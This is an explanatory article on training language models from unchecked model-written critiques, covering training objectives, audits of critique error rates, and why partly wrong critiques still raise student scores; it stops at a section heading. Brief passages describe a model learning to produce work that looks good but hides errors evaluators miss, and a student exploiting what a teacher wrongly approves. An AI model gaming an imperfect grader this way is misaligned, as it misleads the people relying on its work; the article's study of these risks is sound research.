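# Training on model-written critiques whose correctness nobody has checked

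## What is a model-written critique, and how is a model trained on it?

Language models learn mostly from books and web text, but the later stages of training use material that developers prepare for the purpose, such as questions with good answers, or rankings of one answer against another. Critiques are a newer kind of prepared material. A critique assesses an answer by naming its flaws and giving reasons, and it normally ends with a verdict, an overall judgment such as "correct", "incorrect" or a score. Language models now write many of the critiques that other language models learn from, and usually nobody checks whether the flaws named in them exist.

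The teacher is the model that writes the critiques, and the student is the model that learns from them. The student may be a copy of the teacher. The questions, answers and critiques together form a critique corpus.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) gives a typical example. The question is how mitosis, ordinary cell division, keeps life going. The answer lists growth, repair, cell replacement and reproduction, and includes the claim that mitosis makes eggs and sperm. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was instructed to explain briefly whether the answer was correct and to end with "right" or "wrong". It correctly objected that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis, then approved the rest and ended with "wrong". Most of the answer was fine, so the verdict leaves out much of the critique's detail, which matters because some training methods use only the verdict.

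### The price of a shirt

A shirt costs 80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? Suppose an answer adds 20% to the sale price and gets 80 × 1.2 = 96. The multiplication is right, but the method is wrong because the discount was 20% of the original price, not of 80. The sale price is 0.8 of the original price, so the original price was 80 / 0.8 = 100. (A 20% discount on 96 would give 76.80.) A teacher might write the following four critiques, three about the wrong answer and one about the right one.

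| Kind | Answer under review | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound critique | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | The discount was 20% of the original price, so 80 is 80% of it. Divide by 0.8 to get 100. | incorrect |
| Miss | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | Adding the 20% back undoes the discount. | correct |
| Unfounded critique | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | 80 × 1.2 is 98. | incorrect |
| False flag | 80 / 0.8 = 100 | The 20% has to go back on top of 80, so dividing by 0.8 is a mistake. | incorrect |

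A miss is a real flaw in the answer that the critique does not report, and a false flag is a reported flaw that the answer does not have. An unfounded critique reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The unfounded critique in the table contains both a false flag and a miss, because it reports a multiplication error that isn't there and does not report the error in method. Anyone who compared only verdicts would still count it as sound.

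It also matters whether a fault recurs. The 98 looks like a random error, meaning that nothing in the question or answer predicts it, and the teacher would probably multiply correctly on the next shirt. A teacher that treats adding 20% as the reverse of a 20% discount makes a systematic error, which recurs on every question of this recognisable kind. It will approve the wrong method and reject the right one, so this one error can cause both the miss and the false flag in the table.

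### Why developers use them, and why few people check them

The plainest reason to use a model instead of a person is cost. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares costs for a simpler job, labelling the opinions in a text. Three crowdworkers together cost about £0.41 per example. A model on rented or owned hardware cost at most about $0.0025, but GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model, cost about $0.36, so the saving depends heavily on the model. Critiques take a person longer to write than opinion labels, so the gap is presumably wider for them.

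In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert describes model-written data as far cheaper than human data and easier to iterate on. If developers change their minds about what they want, they can rewrite the teacher's instructions and quickly generate the corpus again. Faster iteration was one of the motives behind *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a short list of written principles. The model went through four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, producing more than 730,000 critiques, far more than anyone would have commissioned from people.

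People cannot judge some answers well, however much money is spent on evaluation. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. If human evaluators overlook such flaws, a model trained on their ratings may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors they regularly miss. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that criticizing an answer demands less of a supervisor than judging it. A supervisor too weak to solve a problem may still be able to point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs attention.

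The critiques go unchecked for the same reasons. People rated critiques by hand for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), and a short one took them about 5 to 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 critiques and read 50 of them. Checking all 50,000 at that pace would take between 4,000 and 12,500 hours, or roughly two to six years of one person's full-time work. Critiques of arithmetic would take less time to check, and critiques of research mathematics would take much more.

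Reading the critiques doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either, even in school algebra. Wang and colleagues found a faulty critique in which GPT-4o approved (−5 ± i√4191)/86 as the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0. The paper presents this as an example of a mistake, but its own correction, (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, is also wrong because it keeps a value of 238 for the term 4ac, which is really 192.64. The correct roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86.

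Developers sometimes check every critique when the corpus is small. For *MuseCritic* (2026), a model that assesses songs, eight music experts reviewed critiques written by Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Two of them listened to each song, and a critique entered the corpus only if both found it accurate and free of invented claims. Gemini rewrote the rejected critiques, and the experts reviewed them again. The final corpus held 2,199 examples. Most developers want far more than that, and if the student's test scores rise without this checking, they have little reason to go back and read the critiques.

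### Critique as target

A student can learn to write the teacher's critiques. It receives a question *x* and an answer *y*, and training raises the probability that it assigns to the teacher's critique *c*:

$$\max_\theta\ \log P_\theta(c \mid x, y), \qquad \log P_\theta(c \mid x, y) = \sum_t \log P_\theta(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the student's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The critique is a string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), *c*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *c*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. Training makes each token of the critique as probable as possible, given the question, the answer and the critique so far. The formula has no term for the tokens of *y*, so the student isn't directly trained to write the wrong answer.

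Wang and colleagues named this method critique fine-tuning (CFT). After training, the student answers questions without writing critiques. The hypothesis is that practice in assessing answers makes a model better at producing them.

This formula trains the student to reproduce every word of the critique, true or false. From the miss, the student learns to approve 80 × 1.2 and to write that adding 20% undoes the discount. From the unfounded critique, it learns the right verdict along with a false product, 80 × 1.2 = 98, but not that the mistake was about what the 20% was a percentage of. From the false flag, it learns to object to 80 / 0.8, the step that solves the problem. The student may or may not repeat these errors when it works out the price of the next shirt itself, because it has practised marking answers, not giving them.

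### Critique as context

Alternatively the student reads the critique and learns to write a better answer, ŷ:

$$\max_\theta\ \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, y, c)$$

This objective trains the student to make the improved answer as probable as possible, given the question, the first answer and the critique. The critique is now part of the input, so the student isn't trained to produce it.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula directly. The student writes the first answer, and the teacher writes the critique and the revision. After training, the student is given only the question, without a draft or critique, so this method too relies on a skill carrying over from training to a different situation. Bai and colleagues instead train only on the question and the revision, so the objective becomes log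 *P*_θ(ŷ | *x*) and the critique affects the student only through its effect on the revision.

In the training step, Jin and colleagues use two copies of one model instead of a finished ŷ, and show the critique to only one copy. The copy without the critique writes an answer, and the copy with it grades each token by the probability it assigns to that token given the critique. This is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own outputs and a teacher grades each token.

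The effect of a faulty critique on the student depends on how the model that writes ŷ responds to it. The miss points to no error, so the improved answer stays at 96 and the student learns to give 96. Given the unfounded critique, a reviser that follows it literally will write 98, but one that starts over on reading "incorrect" may well reach 100. In that case a false critique has led to a good training example, which under the constitutional method contains no trace of the false reason. The false flag does the most harm if the reviser follows it, because the reviser then replaces a correct 100 with 96.

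Jin and colleagues measured something close to that last case, without any training. They picked out critiques that had led a model to change a right answer into a wrong one and gave them to the same model alongside its other attempts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model solved 68.2% of the problems within four attempts with these critiques and 74.8% with no critique. By sixteen attempts, the gap had shrunk to half a percentage point. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, the model did better with these critiques than with none, scoring 88.0% compared with 77.8% at sixteen attempts. So a misleading critique can lower a model's score, but a capable reviser often seems to gain from being prompted to look again, whatever the critique's content.

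### Critique as reward

In reinforcement learning the student writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. A critique can supply the score:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ c \sim T(\cdot \mid x, y)}\,[\,s(c)\,]$$

Here *T* is the teacher and *s*(*c*) is the score in the critique's verdict. Training adjusts the student so that its answers get the highest possible average score from the teacher. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a model to write mathematical proofs this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their teacher lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

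The student receives only the score. Suppose the score in the shirt example is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The unfounded critique gives 96 a score of 0, as the sound critique does, so its nonsense about 98 has no effect. The miss gives 96 a score of 1, which makes the student more likely to multiply by 1.2. The false flag gives 100 a score of 0, which makes the student less likely to divide by 0.8. A teacher with the systematic error described above would make both mistakes on every such question, and the student would then get its highest scores for wrong answers.

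Reinforcement learning also differs from the other two methods because the student keeps writing new answers, so it can find and repeat whatever the teacher wrongly approves. In the other two methods, the target or context comes from a fixed text, and a mistake in it does not grow.

### From 2022 to 2026

In the first large experiment with critique-writing models, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on critiques that people had written, then gave the models' own critiques to human evaluators, who could ignore them. OpenAI reported that evaluators with this help found about 50% more flaws in summaries, and that the share who spotted a deliberately planted flaw rose from 27% to 45%. Saunders and colleagues also had people judge whether individual critiques were valid, and trained the models on those judgments.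 Constitutional training followed in December 2022 and removed the human reader for harmful answers, with the model using its own critique to revise its answer. In 2025, critique fine-tuning made the critique itself the training target. In November of that year, DeepSeekMath-V2 used a trained proof verifier's score as the reward, and in the last two rounds of its training an automatic procedure replaced the human experts who had been labelling proofs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a general-purpose model trained in a similar way. For tasks with no simple test of correctness, its developers dropped the usual separate scoring model, which needs extensive human labelling. Instead, the model being trained scored answers against written criteria, with what they call a minimal set of human annotations.

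## How often are model-written critiques wrong?

Three audits from 2025 and 2026 found error rates between 16% and 27%, counting either faulty critiques or reported flaws that were not real. All three covered only or mostly mathematics, and two used samples of 50 or fewer. None measured what share of the real flaws the teacher had found.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and false flags lower it. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critique reports, and misses lower it. If *R* is the number of real flaws reported, *F* the number of false flags and *M* the number of misses, then:

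$$\text{precision} = \frac{R}{R+F}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{R}{R+M}$$

Suppose an essay contains ten factual errors. A cautious critique lists four errors, all real, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%. A longer critique lists fifteen, nine of them real, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%. Training a student model to write the cautious critique teaches it to overlook six errors, while training it to write the longer one teaches it to object to six true statements.

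Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because a reader only has to compare each reported flaw with the answer. Measuring recall requires finding every flaw in the answer, and a difficult answer may contain some that neither the teacher nor the reader notices. Most audits therefore measure precision or just count the critiques that contain a mistake.

The share of reported flaws that are real can differ a lot from the share of critiques with no false flags. If 80% of reported flaws are real and the false ones fall at random, a critique that reports four flaws has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of containing no false flags. False flags probably cluster in critiques of the hardest answers, which would raise that chance, but "80% accurate" can still describe two very different corpora, depending on whether it refers to flaws or whole critiques.

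### Three audits

Wang and colleagues found inaccuracies in about 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques they read. Their count combines objections to correct steps, missed errors and imprecise explanations, so a loosely worded critique counts as much as one that approves a wrong answer.

In one example, GPT-4o wrote a critique whose only error was its verdict. The question was about a failed attempt to disprove the fact that two random points on the surface of a sphere in very many dimensions almost always lie nearly at right angles, as seen from the centre. The answer correctly explained that the attempt had not chosen its points independently and uniformly. GPT-4o wrote that the answer was on the right track and rephrased its explanation, but ended with "wrong". A check of the critique's individual claims would have passed it.

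In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made critiquing easier for their teacher, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by showing it a correct solution next to each answer, with instructions not to mention it. They then discarded every critique whose verdict was wrong. Even so, people judged the content right in only 24 of 30 critiques (80.0%) in one sample and 23 of 30 (76.7%) in another. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged one more critique right in each sample. The paper doesn't explain what standard the human readers applied, and its own example of a critique shows that the standard matters.

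In that example, 16 teams play in a championship, and the task is to find the smallest number of games such that, among any three teams, at least two have met. The answer under review was 65. The critique rejects it and gives the correct answer, 56, which is reached by splitting the teams into two groups of eight and having everyone play within their group (28 + 28 games). But the critique's first step describes the task as avoiding three teams that have all played one another, instead of three teams of which no two have met. Two steps later it states the condition correctly. A strict reader would reject the critique for this error, though someone who checked only the objection to 65 would accept it.

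*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which introduces a training method called CriticOPD, contains the most recent audit and counts individual reported errors rather than whole critiques. The researchers took 85 wrong solutions that a student model had written to mathematics problems. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had solved each of these problems in at least half of its own attempts. They cut each solution at seven points and had the teacher list the errors up to each cut without seeing the correct answer. Qwen3-8B, which was given the correct answer, then judged whether each reported error was real. It judged 73% to 81% of them to be real. For 106 wrong solutions from a smaller student, the range was 77% to 84%.

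Precision hardly varied with how often the teacher could still reach the right answer if it took over from the student at the cut. It was 73% where the teacher succeeded in under a fifth of its attempts and 74% where it succeeded in at least four fifths. So a teacher can often point out an error that would have misled it if it had been writing the solution. The test did not cover problems that the teacher can't normally solve from the start, and its objections may be less reliable there.

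The standard for a real error was generous. Qwen3-8B also counted a step as an error if it was wrong only because it used an earlier wrong result, or if it merely repeated a wrong result, so one mistake by the student could lead to several valid flags.

Every solution in the test also ended in a wrong answer, which favours the teacher because there was nearly always a flaw to find. Suppose a teacher reports one flaw in each of 100 wrong answers, and 77 of those flaws are real. If it also reports one flaw in each of 20 out of 100 correct answers, its precision falls from 77% to 64% (77/120), although its critiques of the wrong answers haven't changed. Critique corpora usually contain many correct answers. In the corpus that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct.

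Using a model as judge adds another uncertainty. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of critiques with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.66 when GPT-4 could consult a good critique that people had checked, and 0.47 when it could not. The average for human raters was 0.79. In one case, a user had asked for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and received a repeating list of vegetables and other ingredients. The critique was one sentence noting that the recipe was missing. GPT-4 gave it 8 out of 10 without the checked critique and 2 out of 10 with it. Current models are better judges than GPT-4 was, but Qwen3-8B is small and had only the correct final answer to go by.

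### What a sample of 50 can settle

A small sample leaves a wide range of possible error rates. If a share *p̂* of *n* critiques is faulty, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the sample:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96, this is a 95% interval, meaning that about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way from random samples would contain the true rate. If 10 of 50 sampled critiques are faulty, *p̂* is 0.2 and the formula gives (0.238 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or roughly 11% to 33%. In a corpus of 50,000 critiques, that would be between about 5,600 and 16,500 faulty ones.

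The samples of 30 give even less certain estimates. With 24 sound critiques in 30, the true share of sound critiques could be from 63% to 90%, and with 23 in 30 it could be from 59% to 88%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether GPT-4o is more or less accurate than a small model that had seen the correct solution. Even if a sample of 50 contained no faulty critiques, the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

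A developer would have to read about 250 critiques to estimate a rate near 20% to within five percentage points either way. The formula is valid only if the samples are random and the readers make no mistakes. The second condition is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues published a wrong correction to one of their two examples. The formula would give too narrow a range for the CriticOPD test, because many of the reported flaws come from the same 85 solutions and some concern the same mistake.

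### Kinds of error

Developers also need to know what kinds of mistakes a teacher makes. In 2024, Lan and colleagues compared 35 models on CriticEval, a benchmark, or standard set of test cases. Human annotators sorted the faults in the models' work into eleven named types and "other". Six of the types apply to critiques of a single answer, and the rest mostly concern comparisons of two answers or attempts to correct one.

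Largely the same team drew up a second list of faults in critiques that year, in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They collected critiques from four models and merged the good parts into a corpus called MultiCritique. Each critique was a list of entries, and each entry gave a flaw's location, a description, a criterion, a severity and a suggested correction. People defined six ways an entry could be faulty and weighted each from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. GPT-4 then sorted the entries by these faults. MetaCritique, another 2024 method, which Lan and colleagues mention in *CriticEval*, also splits a critique into small units of information and verifies them one by one.

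The table combines the two lists. Its examples are invented, and they are all about the wrong answer to the shirt problem, 80 × 1.2 = 96. The right answer is 100.

| Fault | Example | In CriticEval's list? | MultiCritique weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | "Adding the 20% back undoes the discount." | yes | no category |
| False flag | "80 × 1.2 is 98." | yes | 5 |
| Wrong description of a real flaw | "Multiplying by 1.2 is wrong because a discount is a fixed sum." | yes | 4 |
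| Wrong suggestion | "The 20% was of the original price, so take 20% off 80." | yes | 4 |
| Wrong criterion | The wrong method appears under "clarity". | no | 2 |
| Wrong severity | "The percentage is of the wrong amount, but this is negligible." | no | 1 |
| Unhelpful suggestion | "Explain what a discount is." | yes, as a poor suggestion | 1 |
| Padding or needless complexity | A page of algebra about one multiplication | yes | no category |

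MultiCritique treats a false flag as the worst fault. It has no category for missed flaws because GPT-4 sorted only the flaws that a critique reported. MultiCritique measured each critique's quality by the total weight of its faulty entries, so a critique that reported nothing would get the same perfect total as one that found every flaw. Merging critiques from four models partly compensates, since one model may notice what another overlooks. In CriticEval, which does count misses, the most common faults in critiques of single answers were missed errors and missing or poor suggestions. A developer who measures only precision would not detect the missed errors.

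In published cases, a single critique often has several of these faults. In a CriticEval example, a user asked for music from the 1920s, and the answer named "King of the Jazz Band" and "In the Mood". Glenn Miller recorded "In the Mood" in 1939, and the other title could not be identified as a song from any era, according to the human-checked critique. Qwen-72B-Chat's critique accepted both titles and suggested adding that Paul Whiteman's orchestra had performed "King of the Jazz Band". A student model that followed this suggestion would have added an invented fact to a wrong answer.

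A model can also make opposite mistakes on the same question. Wang and colleagues had their trained student critique its own answers to a problem that asks how many pairs of one bowl and one glass can be made from four bowls and four glasses in matching colours. The problem gives a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example, so the two colours in a pair can differ. The model approved an answer that assumed they had to match and counted only one valid pairing. It rejected another answer, which correctly gave 4 × 4 = 16, wrongly saying that this answer assumed the colours had to match.

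### Planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to review computer code. They estimated its recall by inserting bugs into the code themselves. Some of the bugs it had to find were hard to spot. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's address began with those letters, so a file in another folder whose name started the same way would also pass.

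A contractor planted a subtle bug in code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor then ran a critique-writing model on the altered code three times and was supposed to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code from 1 to 7 on whether they caught the planted bug, whether they covered all serious problems, whether they contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful they were overall.

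Critiques of unaltered code are harder to rate than critiques of code with a planted bug, where the rater knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention. With unaltered code, the rater may not understand an obscure objection, may miss the same problem that the critique missed, or may be looking at code with no serious flaw. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug.

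Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. This suggests that models already had better recall than typical paid reviewers in 2024, at least for bugs of this kind.

The models also invented bugs, and they invented more of them in longer critiques. Each extra comment gives a critique another chance to mention the real bug and another chance to be wrong. McAleese and colleagues turned this trade-off into a setting. For each answer they generated 28 candidate critiques in a search and kept the one with the highest value of

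$$r(c) + \lambda\,k(c)$$

Here *r*(*c*) is the predicted human rating of critique *c*, *k*(*c*) is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a bonus for each passage. In its usual setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false flags, so a teacher has no single error rate. If a developer audits a teacher and then asks it for more thorough critiques, they can no longer rely on the audit's result.

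When contractors revised CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The revised critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented bugs.

Planted bugs are unrepresentative of the mistakes that models make. On average, they were harder to find and more severe than the natural bugs in a second test set, made up of errors that people had already caught in ChatGPT's code. That second set has the opposite bias, since it leaves out every error that people overlooked. They evidently overlooked many, because CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code. Neither test set can measure what share of all the flaws in ordinary answers a teacher finds.

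### Other subjects and stronger teachers

The collection from which Wang and colleagues drew their material is about 4% humanities questions and 65% mathematics. A random sample of 50 would contain about two humanities questions, so the 20% figure is almost no evidence of how often critiques of history essays are wrong, let alone critiques of advice or conduct.

CriticEval covers nine tasks, including translation, summaries, general chat and harmlessness (whether an answer helps a user do harm). GPT-4 drafted critiques for each task, and human annotators corrected them. Lan and colleagues report an average revision rate of 25.22% for critiques of single answers, but don't state whether this is the share of critiques changed or the share of text. They acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat, so the true error rate may be higher. The average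 also gives no separate rate for harmlessness, the task closest to a model's values.

None of the teachers in these audits is close to the best models of late 2026. A stronger teacher would presumably make fewer mistakes about the same answers, but developers use stronger teachers to criticise better answers, whose flaws are harder to see. In CriticEval, annotators classed 75% of the errors in low-quality answers as obvious. In high-quality answers, only 20% were obvious and 48% were subtle. The models' critiques scored an average of 5.14 out of 10 on the low-quality answers and 4.66 on the high-quality ones. An audit of critiques of weak answers will therefore tend to overstate how well the same teacher critiques good ones.

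Testers could also measure recall for some kinds of conduct by planting flaws. For example, a tester could insert a false promise into an honest answer and see whether the teacher reports it. This would not work for flaws such as being too blunt or too cautious, because reasonable readers may disagree about whether an answer has them.

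## Why can partly wrong critiques still improve the student?

Students often score higher after training on unchecked critiques, even when a sizable share of them are wrong. Much of the gain seems to come from skills the student already had and from revised answers that are correct even when the critique is wrong. The content of the critiques still matters, because students learn less from critiques that don't fit the answer. Researchers know much less about critiques that fit the answer but are subtly false.

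### The critique fine-tuning experiment

Wang and colleagues compared four corpora of 50,000 examples each, all based on WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational websites. The first contained the original answers, more than half of them wrong. The second contained answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, the third contained answers that GPT-4o wrote, and the fourth contained GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers. The students were three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

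| Training corpus | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on the critiques gave every student its best average, although about 20% of the audited sample contained errors. GPT-4o's verdicts were probably unreliable too. It approved about 28,000 of the 50,000 original answers (56%). If more than half of the answers were wrong, as the paper states, GPT-4o must have approved at least 3,000 wrong ones. This is only a rough check, because the paper doesn't explain the basis for "more than half".

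Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the critiques beat training it on GPT-4o's own answers by an average of 6.7 points, but much of that lead comes from a few benchmarks. The lead was 16.6 points on Minerva-Math, a set of undergraduate-level problems, and the average would fall to 4.7 without that benchmark. Two other benchmarks are short competition exams, AIME24 with 30 questions and AMC23 with 40. Four extra correct answers on those two exams account for almost 2 of the 6.7 points.

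Wang and colleagues also saved several copies of each student during training and reported the scores of the one that did best on MATH-500. MATH-500 is drawn from MATH, one of the six benchmarks, so this choice probably raised the scores slightly for every corpus. But it can't explain much of the gain, because when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested the released student, it averaged 48.9 on five benchmarks, close to the 50.2 its developers reported. The length of the critiques doesn't explain the gain either, since a corpus of shorter ones still brought the average to 55.2.

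A more important limit is that the benchmarks score the student's answers, not its critiques, so it could have learned many of GPT-4o's false objections without any effect on these scores. Its MATH results suggest that it was a poor critic. With the same randomness setting throughout, it scored 78.8 when it simply answered, 77.2 when it also criticised and corrected its answer in the same response, and 77.9 when it criticised its answer separately and could try again up to eight times. Practice in writing critiques had made it better at answering, but its own critiques did not help it further.

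Wang and colleagues also tried a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0 when trained on its critiques, 5.1 points lower than with GPT-4o's critiques but still slightly higher than with GPT-4o's own answers. Jin and colleagues train students on filtered critiques from models weaker than the student. A weaker teacher presumably makes more mistakes, but it may also explain real flaws less clearly. Because of this, and because nobody measured GPT-4o-mini's error rate, we can't use the 5.1-point difference to estimate how much each additional percentage point of faulty critiques lowers the score.

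### Inaccurate critiques in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues encountered the same puzzle in 2022, in training meant to shape a model's conduct. They read samples from the largest model in their Constitutional AI experiments, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques of its own answers were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revised answers were still generally more harmless than the originals.

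They then tried asking for a revision without a critique. They compared the results using a preference model, which had been trained on human judgments to predict which answers people would find less harmful. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but critiques made no noticeable difference for large models. One likely reason is that the revision request already included an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal. A large model can recognise that instructions for breaking into a neighbour's wifi are harmful without writing a critique first.

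False critiques can still affect a revision in ways that a harmlessness score doesn't capture. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. After two rounds of revision, the answer calls stealing unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing suggests that the user is a child. The last revision still advises against stealing and suggests food banks, but no longer mentions that theft is illegal, so it is as harmless as before but slightly less informative. Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from every round, so the student would have been trained on changes like this one.

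### Random errors

One explanation for the gains is that the teacher's errors are scattered while its sound critiques agree with one another. Take one recognisable kind of question and answer, such as the shirt problem with the wrong method. Let *q*(*c*) be the share of cases in which the teacher writes critique *c*, and *p*(*c*) the probability that the student assigns to it. When the critique is the training target, training minimises

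$$-\sum_c q(c)\,\log p(c)$$

This sum is lowest when *p*(*c*) = *q*(*c*) for every critique, so a student that fits the corpus perfectly writes each critique as often as the teacher does. Suppose the teacher makes the sound objection 80% of the time and each of twenty different slips, such as claiming that 80 × 1.2 is 98 or 94, about 1% of the time. If the student always writes its most probable critique, it will make the sound objection every time and be more reliable than its teacher. This doesn't work for a systematic error, because the teacher repeats the same false critique and more examples only make the student more likely to repeat it.

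The share of critiques that an audit finds faulty also overstates how much of the training text is false, because an audit counts a whole critique as faulty if it contains one bad claim, while training works token by token. If a fifth of the critiques are faulty and each of those has one false sentence out of eight, only 2.5% of the sentences in the corpus are false.

*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada et al., 2023) tested the effect of random errors in feedback, using language models with fewer than a billion parameters. One model, the generator, turned word problems into equations, and another, the critic, gave it feedback such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". During training the critic was given the correct equation, so its feedback was accurate. When the researchers replaced less than half of this feedback with random feedback, the generator did about as well as with perfect feedback.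 When they replaced more than three quarters, the generator learned to ignore the critic, and accurate feedback no longer helped it in later tests.

This result supports the explanation only under mild conditions. The errors were random by design, and the generator always trained towards a correct equation, whatever the feedback. In critique fine-tuning, by contrast, the student trains towards the faulty text itself. Errors in a target don't always cancel out. More than half of the answers in the table's first corpus were wrong, and training on them reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average from 37.4 to 20.2. No one has sorted the errors in GPT-4o's critiques into random and systematic ones, so we don't know how far cancellation reduces the harm to a student trained on them. Cancellation could explain why the errors do little damage, but not why the student improves so much.

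### Skills the student already has

The student may improve because the critiques prompt it to use what it learned in earlier training. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave the clearest demonstration by training on critiques of answers to a single problem, a school-level question about wind pressure on a sail. They collected 100 answers, had seven models criticise each one, removed the critiques they found incorrect or inconsistent, and kept 600 of the rest.

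Training on these 600 critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.3 to 42.2. The untrained model scored 32.2 under a more careful evaluation, which reduces the gain to 10 points. The critiques all concern one problem about wind on a sail and contain almost nothing about geometry or probability, so the student must already have had most of the mathematical ability it needed. Training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem reduced its average to 22.9. Something about training the student to assess many different attempts seems to have helped.

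The gain also depends heavily on the student. The same method raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from Meta, by only 4.2 points. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Rulin Shao and colleagues that reinforcement learning with random or even incorrect rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models, but not Llama or OLMo, another open model family. So for some students, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the training signal was correct.

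Results from the corpus of 50,000 GPT-4o critiques show the same dependence. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.3 to 43.5, but which became much worse at following instructions. Another team had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same critiques, and its average on nearly the same five benchmarks rose from 43.3 to 64.5. The two teams used different training settings, but the accuracy of the critiques was the same, so it can't explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to answer questions, which may have left fewer unused skills for the critiques to bring out.

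*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports one case in which training on the corpus of GPT-4o critiques reduced a model's performance. That model already wrote out long reasoning before answering, and imitating the critiques, which contain only short reasoning, may have partly undone that habit.

Prompting is not the whole explanation, however, because the teacher's knowledge also matters. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an experiment with agents, models that carry out tasks step by step. The teacher criticised the agents' actions after being given the correct actions, the user's situation and the criteria for success. When the researchers withheld this information and trained three small students on the new critiques, the students' success fell by 7.5% on average. Shortening the teacher's detailed instructions had much less effect, as long as it still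 had the information. This is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, because the teacher was the same model throughout and only its information about the task changed.

### Correct revisions after faulty critiques

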